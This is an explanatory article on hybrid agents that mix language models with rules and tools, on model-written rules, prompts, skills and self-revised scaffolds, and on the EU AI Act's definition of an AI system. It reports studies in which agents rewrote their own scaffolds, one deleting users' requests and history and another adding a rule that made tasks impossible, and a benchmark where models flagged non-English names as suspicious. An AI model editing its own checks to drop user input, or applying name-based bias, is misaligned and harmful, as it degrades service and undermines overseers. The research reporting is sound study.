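# Where learned behavior begins in agents that mix language models with rules and tools

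## The parts of a hybrid agent and who writes them

A hybrid agent is a software system in which a language model and ordinary program code together choose and carry out actions. Businesses use such agents to answer customers, process invoices, write software and check loan files. A language model learns its behavior from training data, whereas programmers have traditionally written ordinary code by specifying what should happen in each case. Many definitions of artificial intelligence rely on this difference and exclude software that only follows rules people wrote. The distinction was easy to apply when people wrote all the rules. Language models now write some of them, along with tools and instructions for other models, so it has become hard to say where the learned part of an agent ends.

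### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text or code. Its developers build it with deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as training on examples instead of writing instructions by hand. A network of simple connected units processes huge amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are numbers called weights, when the output is wrong. The first round of training uses billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months, and gives the model its general knowledge. Later rounds shape it with narrower data or with rewards for answers that people prefer. The weights usually stay fixed after release. Even if the model behaves as though it follows a rule such as "treat a missed rent payment as a warning sign", the weights contain no readable line that states the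 rule.

By itself, the model only turns text into text. It cannot look up a credit record, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) therefore counts a model as an agent only if it also has at least some memory to carry information between calls and some tools to act with. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), writes this as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness", where LLM stands for large language model and the harness is the code around it.

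Another word for the harness is scaffold. It covers everything around the model that makes it an agent: the control loop that calls the model again and again, the rules, the memory, the tools and the prompts. A tool is a piece of code that the agent can call, such as a calculator, a database query or a payment function. A prompt is the written instructions that the model receives each time it runs. (Some authors keep "scaffold" for what exists before a run and "harness" for what operates during it. Gertler and colleagues reject the split, because running systems keep rebuilding the first part as they go.)

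The scaffold greatly affects what the agent can do. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-software tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. The exact ratio is unreliable because the scores represent only about one task and six, and the comparison did not hold computing effort equal. They also cite a larger jump on a set of programming problems, where the older model GPT-4, with the same weights, scored 2.7% in an early scaffold and 28.3% in an optimized one.

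### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a lender uses an agent to process applications for personal loans. The cycle starts when the scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions ("get a credit report before making any offer"), descriptions of the tools, the application and whatever has happened in the case so far. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes an agent whose standing instructions alone come from six modules, including rules of behavior, notes on how to use each tool and memory from earlier sessions.

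The scaffold sends this text to the model, which returns more text. The output may be a finished answer, but early in a case it is more likely to be a request in a fixed format, such as `get_credit_report` with the applicant's number. This request is only text that the surrounding code can parse, and the model has not fetched anything yet.

Ordinary code then checks the model's output against the rules. Suppose the lender requires an employee's signature on any offer above 20,000 euros, and the model outputs an unsigned offer of 25,000. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, calls this arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The rules can admit the proposal, refuse it with a reason, or narrow it. Here, the code might send the offer back to the model with the reason for the refusal, or cut it to 20,000.

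If a request passes, the scaffold runs the tool. For the credit report, it queries a credit bureau and receives the file. The scaffold then adds the result to the text of the case and calls the model again, which starts the next round. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or the code reaches its limit on rounds.

Putting "never offer more than 20,000 euros without a signature" in the prompt makes compliance likely, while putting it in the rule check blocks any offer that violates it. Gertler and colleagues stress that written guidance is only context for the model, and that a mandatory check needs a control the model cannot waive. For the same reason, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes deterministic handlers in its list of parts. These handlers are ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input, used for steps too sensitive to leave to the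 model.

The guarantee doesn't cover the rule's inputs, though. *Governing the Edge* (2026) presents a prototype for insurance underwriting with ten fixed rules. Some are hard stops, which send a case to a human however confident the system is. But the hard stops read fields that the system extracted from the submitted document, such as a driver's traffic violations, and no outside database confirms those fields yet. If the extraction misses a violation, the rule runs as intended and lets the case through. The lender has the same problem, because its limit on debt relative to income depends on the income figure that the model took from a payslip.

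### Who sets the order of the steps

The usual distinction between workflows and agents comes from *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the order of the steps, and the model carries out some of them. In an agent, the model decides what to do next and which tools to use. A workflow at the lender might always extract the income, fetch the credit report, compute a ratio and draft a summary, with a code check after each step. An agent might start by requesting the credit report for one applicant and by asking another about a missing payslip. The order of the agent's steps depends on the model's weights, the prompt and the facts of the case, and nobody wrote it down beforehand.

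Real systems mix the two. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype built at Austria's Erste Bank that turns the bank's lending policy into a list of rules. The outer layer is a workflow in which code goes through the policy's 90 numbered paragraphs and calls the model on each. Within a paragraph, the system is an agent. The model can request other paragraphs, sample loan applications or a table of national thresholds, in any order, before it saves a rule or discards the paragraph.

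People use the word "agent" loosely. Anthropic reports that some of its customers also apply it to prescriptive workflows, and Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU AI Act does not define it. Here, "hybrid agent" covers both prescriptive workflows and more autonomous systems, because a language model can still carry out steps whose order is fixed.

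### Where the behavior sits

Behavior in such a system can sit in four places: the model's weights, the prompts, the rule files and the code of the tools.

Behavior learned in the weights can be hard to see until someone tests for it. *MortarBench* (2026), a set of tests for mortgage agents by Toles, Lu and colleagues, inserted deposits into bank statements and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The inserted deposits differed only in the payer's name. The models flagged 15.7% of the deposits with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. Four of the models flagged every deposit with a name in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. No programmer wrote a rule to do this, so an auditor who read the prompt, the rule file and the tool code would not find one.

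The other three places hold text that a person can open and read. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) counts a component as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters, together with the architecture needed to run them. Weights are therefore part of the model, while a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions, is part of the surrounding system, however strongly it steers the output. Filters on inputs and outputs can belong to either, because one developer may write a filter as a list of rules and another may train it on examples. A tool could also contain a trained model, but the lender's tools are all deterministic code.

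This test sorts components by what they are made of, not by who wrote them. Prompts, rules and tools may be written by a person, a model or both. A hand-written rule is logic that a person specified and coded, while a model-written rule is logic that a language model produced in ordinary code or text, and the two can be identical. Mixed authorship is common enough that the catalogue by Handschuh and colleagues has an entry for it, "Model as Author", in which a model drafts a rule, a program checks the draft against test cases, and a person adopts, edits or rejects it. Gertler and colleagues note that some coding agents already generate parts of their own scaffolds.

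### The lender's agent in four versions

Lending is a good example, partly because the EU AI Act lists assessing creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. The lender's agent comes in four versions.

In version A, a language model reads the applications, and people wrote the rules, the tools and the prompt. Toles and colleagues report that mortgage firms have begun to use agents alongside their loan officers, so the setup is realistic. It is also fallible, as the best of the seven models they tested scored 80.8% on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly included items.

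Version B differs only in how the rule file was written. A coding model, which is a language model that writes programs, drafted the file from the lender's written credit policy, and an employee read and approved it. In Voboril's similar prototype at Erste Bank, a model extracted 34 to 36 rules in each of five runs, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in every run. Experts can inspect and correct the list before anyone uses it. But those rules are structured descriptions that a model then applies to each loan file, whereas the rule file in version B is code that runs without a model. A small trial by Handschuh and colleagues is closer to version B in this respect. A model turned one policy sentence, that claims above 500 francs need a receipt, into an executable rule. In all five runs the rule passed six test cases hidden from the model, though in two runs it first needed one repair.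 The researchers add that the method cannot catch a rule that passes every test case but is wrong in situations the cases don't cover.

Version C drops the written policy as the source. A coding agent derives the rule file from past loan outcomes and rewrites it every month, and nobody reads all of it. The closest real system is in payment fraud. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, a project from an internship at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, have a language model rate each transaction from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 meaning "block". A layer of rules then corrects the borderline ratings:

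block = (rating ≥ 4 or escalate) and not release

An escalation rule can block a transaction rated 3, and a release rule can let one rated 4 through. Once a week a language model looks at past mistakes and proposes ingredients for new rules, such as amount thresholds and warning signs. Ordinary code combines these into candidate rules and tests them on transactions whose outcome is known. It accepts an escalation rule only if a cautious estimate of the rule's precision, the share of newly blocked transactions that are fraud, exceeds 1.15 times the precision of the ratings alone. On 16,140 transactions, with one model doing the rating, the rules raised the share of fraud caught by 7.3 percentage points with almost the same blocking rate. The experiments ran with no human in the loop, and in production a human can review each update but doesn't have to.

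It is not obvious who wrote those rules, because a model suggested the pieces, code that people wrote assembled and tested them, and the record of past fraud determined which ones were kept. Version C goes further than *SR-Fraud*, since the lender's coding agent rewrites the whole file and not just the borderline corrections. Tan and colleagues also had to work around not knowing whether blocked payments were honest. Version C has the same problem, because the lender has outcomes only for the loans it granted and can't tell whether refused applicants would have repaid.

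A second fraud system, described in *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026), also uses language models to propose rules. It applies these rules on top of an older scoring program, which stays unchanged. The paper does not compare the language models with rule miners, programs that extract rules from data without a language model, and it names this as its main gap. It therefore remains open whether proposing the rules requires a language model.

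Version D runs the code from version C alone, without a language model. Because there is no model to read letters and payslips, the application has to arrive as typed fields in a form. Handschuh and colleagues remark that after a model has drafted a rule, the organisation keeps the rule and can replace the model. In version D the lender has removed the model without replacing it.

| Version | Who wrote the rule file | Source of the rules | Who has read them | Language model in use |
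|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | People | People's own specification | The people who wrote them | Yes |
| B | A coding model | Written credit policy | An employee, who approved them | Yes |
| C | A coding agent, every month | Past loan outcomes | Nobody in full | Yes |
| D | The coding agent from version C | Past loan outcomes | Nobody in full | No |

Version A runs a trained model, but none of its rules were written by a model. Version D is a list of model-written conditions that the computer executes like any other, with no trained model running. In which of the four versions does learned behavior begin, and at which part?

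## How language models write an agent's rules, tools and prompts

In version C of the lender's agent, a coding agent writes rules from past outcomes. Researchers have taken this idea furthest in games, where outcomes are easy to check. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had a small language model write code that checks the model's moves. They also had it write whole programs that play without any model, a small-scale example of version D. Language models also write agents' prompts, control loops, and files of know-how called skills.

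### AutoHarness step by step

In a chess competition on the website Kaggle, 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, came from illegal moves. A programmer can prevent this by writing a move checker, but each game needs its own, so Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the checkers itself.

The language model receives a description of a game and fills in two empty Python functions. `propose_action` returns a move for a given board, and `is_legal_action` returns whether a given move is legal. The code then plays ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps, and a run stops as soon as the code crashes or the game rejects a move. The critic gathers up to five of these failures, with their error messages, and passes them to the refiner, which is the same language model prompted to repair the code. If `is_legal_action` approved a move that the game rejected,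 the refiner rewrites both functions. If `is_legal_action` correctly flagged the move as illegal, the refiner rewrites only `propose_action`.

After a few rounds there are many versions of the code, and AutoHarness chooses which one to refine next by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options of uncertain quality. Always refining the best version so far can lead to a dead end, because its basic design may be wrong, and picking at random wastes effort on poor versions. AutoHarness keeps a probability distribution over how good each version is, based on its share of legal moves. Each round it draws one random number from every distribution and refines the version with the highest draw. Suppose one version has made 90% legal moves over a long record and another 70% over a short one. Draws for the first all land near 90%, while draws for the second might land anywhere between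 40% and 95%, so the second is sometimes refined. The distributions narrow as results come in, and the search settles on the versions that work. It ends when every move is legal or time runs out.

The weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash stay fixed throughout, and only the text of the code changes. Lou and colleagues still describe the result as learning: "The definition of what is acceptable is itself learned."

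The same search can produce three kinds of code. An action filter lists the legal moves and lets the model choose among them. An action verifier checks the move the model proposes and, if it is illegal, sends it back with a warning. The verifier follows the "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose" arrangement of Handschuh and colleagues, except that a model also wrote the rules. A complete policy picks the move itself, so no language model runs during play.

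Lou and colleagues ran the search on 145 games from TextArena, a collection of text-based games that includes chess, checkers, blackjack and Sudoku. They left out nine games played through free conversation and deleted the lists of available moves that some games display. In new test runs, the finished code prevented all illegal moves in all 145 games. The search took an average of 14.5 rounds for the 32 games that the researchers then used for full matches. Of those 32, 19 took fewer than ten rounds, while chess took 64. The 145 games are less varied than they may appear, because 13 of them are versions of one dice game, each of which took a single round.

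The perfect record also applies only to those test runs. When the language model chose the moves and the code checked them, a few illegal moves still occurred in the one-player games. In the Fifteen Puzzle, for example, the rate of illegal moves was 15.3% without the code's checks and 3.4% with them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash with a verifier won 56.3% of its two-player matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Flash did better than Pro in nine of the 16 games. It also won 64.8% of its matches against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a verifier.

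For the complete policy, the search also has to reward good play. A version scores zero if it makes an illegal move and otherwise

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × reward

where the game's reward lies between 0 and 1. After 89.4 rounds on average, the resulting programs earned a mean reward of 0.870 on 16 one-player games. GPT-5.2-High, an OpenAI model set to reason at length, earned 0.844. Game by game the picture is less flattering, because GPT-5.2-High did better in five games, the programs in three, and the other eight were ties. The programs owe their higher average to wide margins in 2048, the Fifteen Puzzle and Peg Jump. They do have a clear advantage in cost: the runs with GPT-5.2 models came to about 640 dollars, and the programs cost almost nothing to run.

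All of these models are old by now, and the need for a move checker has probably shrunk. GPT-5.2-High already made only legal moves in 14 of the 16 one-player games. The bigger limit is that games have clear rules and violations are detected immediately, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was good.

The paper prints part of the Minesweeper program, which shows what a model-written rule can contain. The program works out which squares the visible numbers prove safe and picks one of them at random. If no square is provably safe, it estimates the risk of each, and for squares away from any number it relies on a fixed total of 10 mines. A comment in the code calls this "a common setup", which suggests that the figure came from the model's general knowledge and not from the game. Once it is in the code, anyone can read the line and change it. The random picks also mean that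 the program isn't deterministic, even though no model is running. (Whether finished code of this kind is still AI in the legal sense is disputed.)

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses such programs mainly because they are readable. An agent can't interpret the weights of another agent's trained network, but a language model can read an opponent's source code and rewrite its own program in response, guided by game scores and by tests of whether the code runs.

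The feedback a model receives strongly affects the code it writes. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had models write one program for ten agents in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if some agents spend effort cleaning a river. When the feedback contained only the average reward, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that earned the group 1.79 points per step. When it also contained measures such as equality and sustainability, the programs earned 2.75. Gallego explains that a low reward can mean too few cleaners or too many, and that the model can use the extra measures to tell which. With these measures, the model wrote programs that adjust the number of cleaners to the pollution, instead of tending to fix the number in advance. The instruction to maximize reward was the same in both cases, so whoever chose the feedback influenced the rules the model wrote.

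### Rewriting the prompt

*Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) defines automatic prompt optimization as searching for a better prompt without changing the model's weights. An early method, AutoPrompt, searched for individual trigger words. Later methods have a language model draft whole instructions, score each draft on example tasks, and use the scores to write new drafts. At the lender, "get a credit report before making any offer" might grow into a page of advice on payslips and overdrafts, with each sentence kept because the score went up. In *SePO* (2026), the model that improves other agents' prompts also rewrites its own.

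Gallego's study also compares optimizing prompts with refining code. GEPA, a prompt optimizer, used the same model and a matched computing budget but rewrote the system prompt instead of the program. It scored 0.77 points per step in Cleanup and 3.45 in Gathering, a simpler apple-collecting game, while the best refined code scored 2.75 and 4.59. The comparison is a little unfair to GEPA because it received only the reward as feedback, but code refined from the reward alone still scored higher, at 1.79 and 4.58. In Gathering, GEPA also scored below the model's first, unrefined programs, which averaged 3.71 but varied a lot.

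This result comes from two small games with three runs each. Coordinating ten agents suits code because a program can do it exactly. The result may not carry over to a job like answering customers' letters, which no short program could do. Even an optimized prompt that scores well only guides the model.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, which an agent opens when needed. Under the definition in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the folder must contain a file of instructions in ordinary language and may also contain scripts, templates and worked examples. The lender's agent might have a skill for reading the payslips of self-employed applicants. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public collections.

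On their benchmark, agents did worse with skills they had written unaided than with no skills. They tested three pairings of a model with its maker's own scaffold, such as Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Skills curated by human experts raised the share of solved tasks by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. When the agent first wrote its own skills and then worked with only those, it scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Judging by the logs, this happened because agents never opened some of the skills they had written, the writing took effort away from the task, and some skills contained confident mistakes.

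These agents could not check whether a skill worked before relying on it. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, this is the main difference from earlier successes. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, stored a skill only after running its code in the game and confirming that it worked.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks are another source of feedback. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026) put an agent through the same desktop tasks 20 to 40 times in each of four applications, including the image editor GIMP and the media player VLC. After each pass, another model read the logs and scores and created, edited or deleted skills in the agent's library. A control agent had the same models and tasks, but its library stayed empty. Once the first agent began using its library, it scored 5.7 to 18.6 points higher on average than the control.

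Those gains are uncertain because each condition ran only once per application. In the word processor Writer, the agent with the library finished 11.8 points ahead, but it had already been 9.1 points ahead when its library was empty. The evidence is stronger in VLC, where the lead grew from 4.7 to 18.6 points. The tasks also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment didn't measure how much the skills would help on new ones. In GIMP, the system kept revising some skills after failures but never completed the original task.

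### Agents that revise their own scaffold

An agent that can edit files can also edit the program that runs it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) traces a progression from human-designed scaffolds, through ADAS, a system in which one agent invents others, to agents such as SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine that modify their own code.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) starts with a 49-line scaffold that contains a prompt of a few sentences, a tool for running commands and a simple loop. A model uses this scaffold to work through 60 tasks from five benchmarks. The same model, still running in the scaffold, then reads the complete logs and scores and edits the scaffold for the next 60 tasks. The model's weights stay fixed. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the scaffold grew to 430 lines over five rounds. The additions cut off overlong outputs,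 shortened conversations that neared the model's limit, and had the model review finished work in a fresh session.

On tasks that Xu had held back, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each gained about five points over the 49-line version, which put them level with Codex and Claude Code, the scaffolds that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic built. GPT-5.6 Sol also gained 12.5 points across five benchmarks not used in the process, but nearly all of the gain came from one. The 49-line scaffold kept failing on that benchmark because search results were too long for the model, and truncating them raised the score from 34 to 90.

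The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna finished 9.2 points below its starting score. Its scaffold deleted old messages, including the users' requests, to save space. Runs became longer because the model was missing information it needed. Luna treated this as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In a later round, even GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible to complete. Xu's procedure accepts any new version that runs, without checking whether it scores better than the old one. In a loan case, an edit like Luna's could delete an applicant's explanation for a missed payment without changing any rule about credit.

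Fixed checks still matter when the agent gets no scores. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, built a system that makes several separate changes to the same version of its code, compares the results, and combines the parts that fit together. Its score on 60 programming tasks rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines, which choose among candidates by running them on tasks, reached 86.7% and 88.3%. The only testing Ren and colleagues kept was a set of ordinary programs that check whether the new code runs and has the required parts, and performance collapsed without these checks.

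*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model, because a frozen model does not guarantee steady behavior. The paper proposes but does not run an experiment to test this. Xu's results with Luna support the basic point, since the agent became much worse while its weights stayed the same.

### How much of the behavior lies outside the weights

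Scaffolds differ in many ways that could matter. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, found that one agent gives the model no tools and another gives it 35. Scaffolds also differ in how much of the history the model sees and in whether the user, the code or the model controls the loop. To measure the effect of the scaffold, researchers change it while keeping the model fixed, then change the model while keeping the scaffold fixed.

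Published scores suggest that both the model and the scaffold matter. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on programming problems, depending on the scaffold. In one of those scaffolds, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. But different teams produced these numbers under different conditions, so controlled comparisons are more informative.

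*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in a simple loop and 84% in a scaffold that splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. That 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault may have spoiled, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools. Tools are part of the scaffold, so this difference doesn't cast doubt on whether the scaffold mattered, but it makes it harder to tell which part did. Starace, who published the hypotheses before collecting the data, had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Instead, the strongest Claude model in the study gained the most on the harder questions.

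Two other experiments compared three models in three scaffolds and came to opposite conclusions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, used 100 programming tasks, with two runs for each combination. Their minimal scaffold has no error recovery, the improved one adds retries and a compressed history, and the full one also checks the work at every step. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

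| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Scores change far more between scaffolds (along the rows) than between models (down the columns). Zhang and colleagues found 7.8 times as much variance between scaffolds as between models. A different model also scores highest in each scaffold. The ranking reversed in six of nine comparisons of two models across two scaffolds, although some of these reversals rest on a lead of half a point, or one run in 200.

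*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 642 programming tasks and found almost the reverse. The model accounted for 2.65% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the scaffold for 0.29%. The difficulty of the task explained 31.7%, and most of the rest was variation from run to run. The scaffold had a larger effect on how many tokens, or small chunks of text, the models processed. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

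The disagreement comes largely from what each team chose to compare. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked models with similar scores and tested them with scaffolds that range from bare to elaborate. Dan and colleagues used three finished scaffolds that all work well, and two of their three models solved over 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. Adding a very weak model or a very bad scaffold could push the ratio either way.

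Even for one fixed set of models and scaffolds, the parts do not add up neatly. Zhang and colleagues divide the variance of the scores like this:

total variance = variance between models + variance between scaffolds + interaction

"Between models" compares each model's average over all scaffolds, and "between scaffolds" compares each scaffold's average over all models. The interaction is the remainder, which arises because a scaffold helps some models more than others. For the nine scores in the table, the three terms are about 0.6, 16.7 and 1.8, or 3%, 88% and 9% of the total. The ratio of 7.8 includes the interaction in both the numerator and the denominator, as (16.7 + 1.8) ÷ (0.6 + 1.8). Without it, the ratio is about 30. The scores don't determine whether the interaction should be attributed to the models or the scaffolds.

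In Starace's results, the scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater raised the score of Opus 4.7 by 28 points over the simple loop, but raised that of GPT-5.5 by less than 2. The 28-point gain depended on both the scaffold and Opus's weights, so it makes little sense to ask how many of the points came from each.

Averages can also hide large differences in individual cases. *ReCreate* (2026) reports a test of one model on a set of software issues, using five human-designed scaffolds. The model solved 147 issues with the best scaffold and 184 with at least one of the five, but only 52 with all five. If the lender's agent behaved similarly, it could have nearly the same error rate with two scaffolds but make mistakes on different applicants.

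In these experiments, any change that follows from replacing the scaffold also counts as a scaffold effect, whoever wrote the scaffold. In Xu's study, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote most of its final scaffold, so the five-point gain would count as a scaffold effect even though the new code came from the same weights. The AutoHarness policies are the extreme case, because code written by a language model produces all of their behavior at run time, without using the weights.

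## What the EU AI Act counts as an AI system

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies most of its duties to "AI systems". If a program doesn't meet the Act's definition of that term, almost none of those duties apply, even if the program decides who gets a loan. Versions A, B and C of the lender's agent almost certainly meet the definition because each runs a language model. Version D is harder to classify because it is a list of model-written conditions that runs without the model.

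### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

Article 3(1) defines an AI system in a single long sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split that sentence into seven elements. The guidelines are the most detailed official reading of the definition, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

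An AI system must be "machine-based", as every program is. It must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but the Commission requires only some independence from human action. A program that takes typed inputs and produces an output by itself has enough autonomy. The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may keep learning in use, but this is optional. It must have "explicit or implicit objectives", which are goals that a developer encodes directly or that show in the system's behavior. It must infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs must be able to "influence physical or virtual environments", which include data flows and other software.

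Version D easily meets six of the seven elements. It runs on a computer, decides on an application once someone has filled in the form, and affects whether that person gets a loan. The definition doesn't require it to learn in use, and its objective, avoiding loans that go bad, is implicit in its thresholds. But much ordinary software would meet these six too. Lawyers at Linklaters, in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, object that most programs run automatically once someone has written them, and that Word needs no ongoing help from Microsoft. So the definition relies almost entirely on inference to separate AI from other programs.

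### Recital 12

The Act explains inference in recital 12, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles, rather than in the articles themselves. A recital gives the reasons for a law, and judges use it to interpret unclear articles. But it is not an operative rule, so recital 12 can't exempt a program that clearly meets Article 3(1).

Two passages in the Act matter most for model-written rules. One excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", where a natural person is a human being as opposed to a company. The other describes the capability to infer as covering both the process of obtaining outputs and a capability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data".

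An algorithm is a procedure for computing something, so the word "algorithms" in the passage covers a list of lending conditions. The coding agent in version C derives such a list from past loans every month, so the passage describes that agent quite well. It is less clear whether the passage describes version D, which contains the derived algorithm but not the program that derived it.

The recital also seems inconsistent. It names "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques that enable inference, and these work from knowledge that is usually encoded by people. Data Protection Report, a blog by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, calls this a contradiction because the recital excludes rules defined by people but includes expert systems, which rely on such rules.

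### How the definition came about

The legislators arrived at this wording after more than two years of argument about scope. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it defined AI as software built with any technique on a list. Minimize Regret's *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), a blog post, reproduces the list, which had three entries:

- machine learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems
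- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods

In slides presenting the proposal for the Commission, Scalzo wrote that the aim was to cover all AI, including "traditional symbolic AI, Machine learning, as well as hybrid ...". Symbolic AI means programs that work with explicit facts and rules. Scalzo added that the Commission might have to adapt the list over time.

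A list that includes statistics and search covers a lot of ordinary software. The blogger was delighted by this, but the member states were concerned that the Act would include traditional software, according to the news site Euractiv, quoted in ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act*. *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, likewise describes the original definition as so broad that it risked catching many straightforward systems.

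The Council of the EU, where the national governments negotiate, adopted a narrower text on December 6, 2022 (Pingen, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). It dropped the entry on statistics, search and optimization. It also required "elements of autonomy" and an ability to infer how to achieve a set of objectives using machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both (WSGR Data Advisor, *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act*, 2022). The governments wanted clear criteria for telling AI from simpler software, but they still included expert systems.

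A narrow definition that covers only sophisticated techniques is also risky, because a short list of hand-written rules can unfairly refuse loans or benefits to thousands of people, and the Act would not protect them. In *What's in a name?*, written for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Renda and Engler (2023) argued for a broader definition, with an AI Office then tailoring the Act's application to the algorithms in each sector and use. They accepted that the definition would catch harmless programs and relied on this tailoring to spare them.

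The EU institutions still disagreed about the definition of an AI system in September 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act* (2023). That November, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, approved a revised definition, according to its explanatory memorandum (OECD, 2024). DailyAI reported at the time that the European Parliament had already agreed to use the OECD's definition and that the new wording would go into the Act. Article 3(1) of the Act closely follows the OECD's wording.

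The OECD's revision removed the requirement that objectives be "human-defined" and added the phrase about inferring how to generate outputs. This wording made a list of techniques unnecessary in the Act's definition. The Council's two categories remain in recital 12 as ways of building a system that can infer.

The OECD's definition has no exclusion for human rules. *What is AI?*, an OECD explainer that does not necessarily represent the organization's views, describes a continuum with "no clear red line". It includes a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop" because the system's rules, which humans typically specify, contain an implicit objective such as obeying the law. Recital 12 calls for close alignment with international organizations, but its next sentence makes an exception that the OECD does not.

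The OECD's explainer also comes closer than the Act to addressing rules written by a model. It says that the representations in symbolic AI may be "human-generated or machine-generated", and it mentions decision-tree learning, in which a program derives a tree of logical conditions from data. For loans, one branch might refuse any applicant whose debts exceed 40% of income and who has missed two payments. The explainer treats the learned tree as symbolic AI that uses machine learning, so readable conditions can be learned from data.

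### The building phase and the use phase

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the definition. A copy on lcbackerblog (2025) is dated February 6, 2025, and the final text is dated July 29, 2025. The guidelines' most important idea for version D is that an AI system has a building phase before deployment and a use phase after it.

The European Commission says the seven elements need not be present throughout both the building phase and the use phase (paragraph 10). It places the process of obtaining outputs mainly in the use phase, and the capability to derive models or algorithms mainly in the building phase (paragraph 28). It considers "infers how to generate outputs" broader than getting a result from an input, and reads it as referring to the building phase (paragraph 29).

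A spam filter shows why the Commission needs two phases. Its developers train it on emails that people have labeled as spam or not spam. The finished filter then sorts new mail and may learn nothing more. If only the use phase counted, the filter would be hard to distinguish from any other program that computes an output from an input.

Version D, like the spam filter, does all its learning before the program runs, but the filter is still a trained model, while version D is ordinary code. Paragraph 29 refers to a system that derives outputs "through AI techniques". The guidelines are consistent with two arguments about version D. One is that the lender built it with such techniques, since a coding agent extracted the conditions from loan data. The other is that only the coding agent used them, and that the coding agent is a separate system.

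A system without a trained model can still count as an AI system under the Act. Article 10, which covers data quality, has a special rule for high-risk AI systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". As amended by the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the rule applies the quality criteria only to these systems' testing data. The rule is binding, and it would make no sense if every AI system had to contain a trained model.

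### Expert systems in, chess programs out

Even if the lender removed the language model and had people write every rule, its system might still count as an AI system under the Act, because the Commission includes some hand-written systems in the definition and excludes others.

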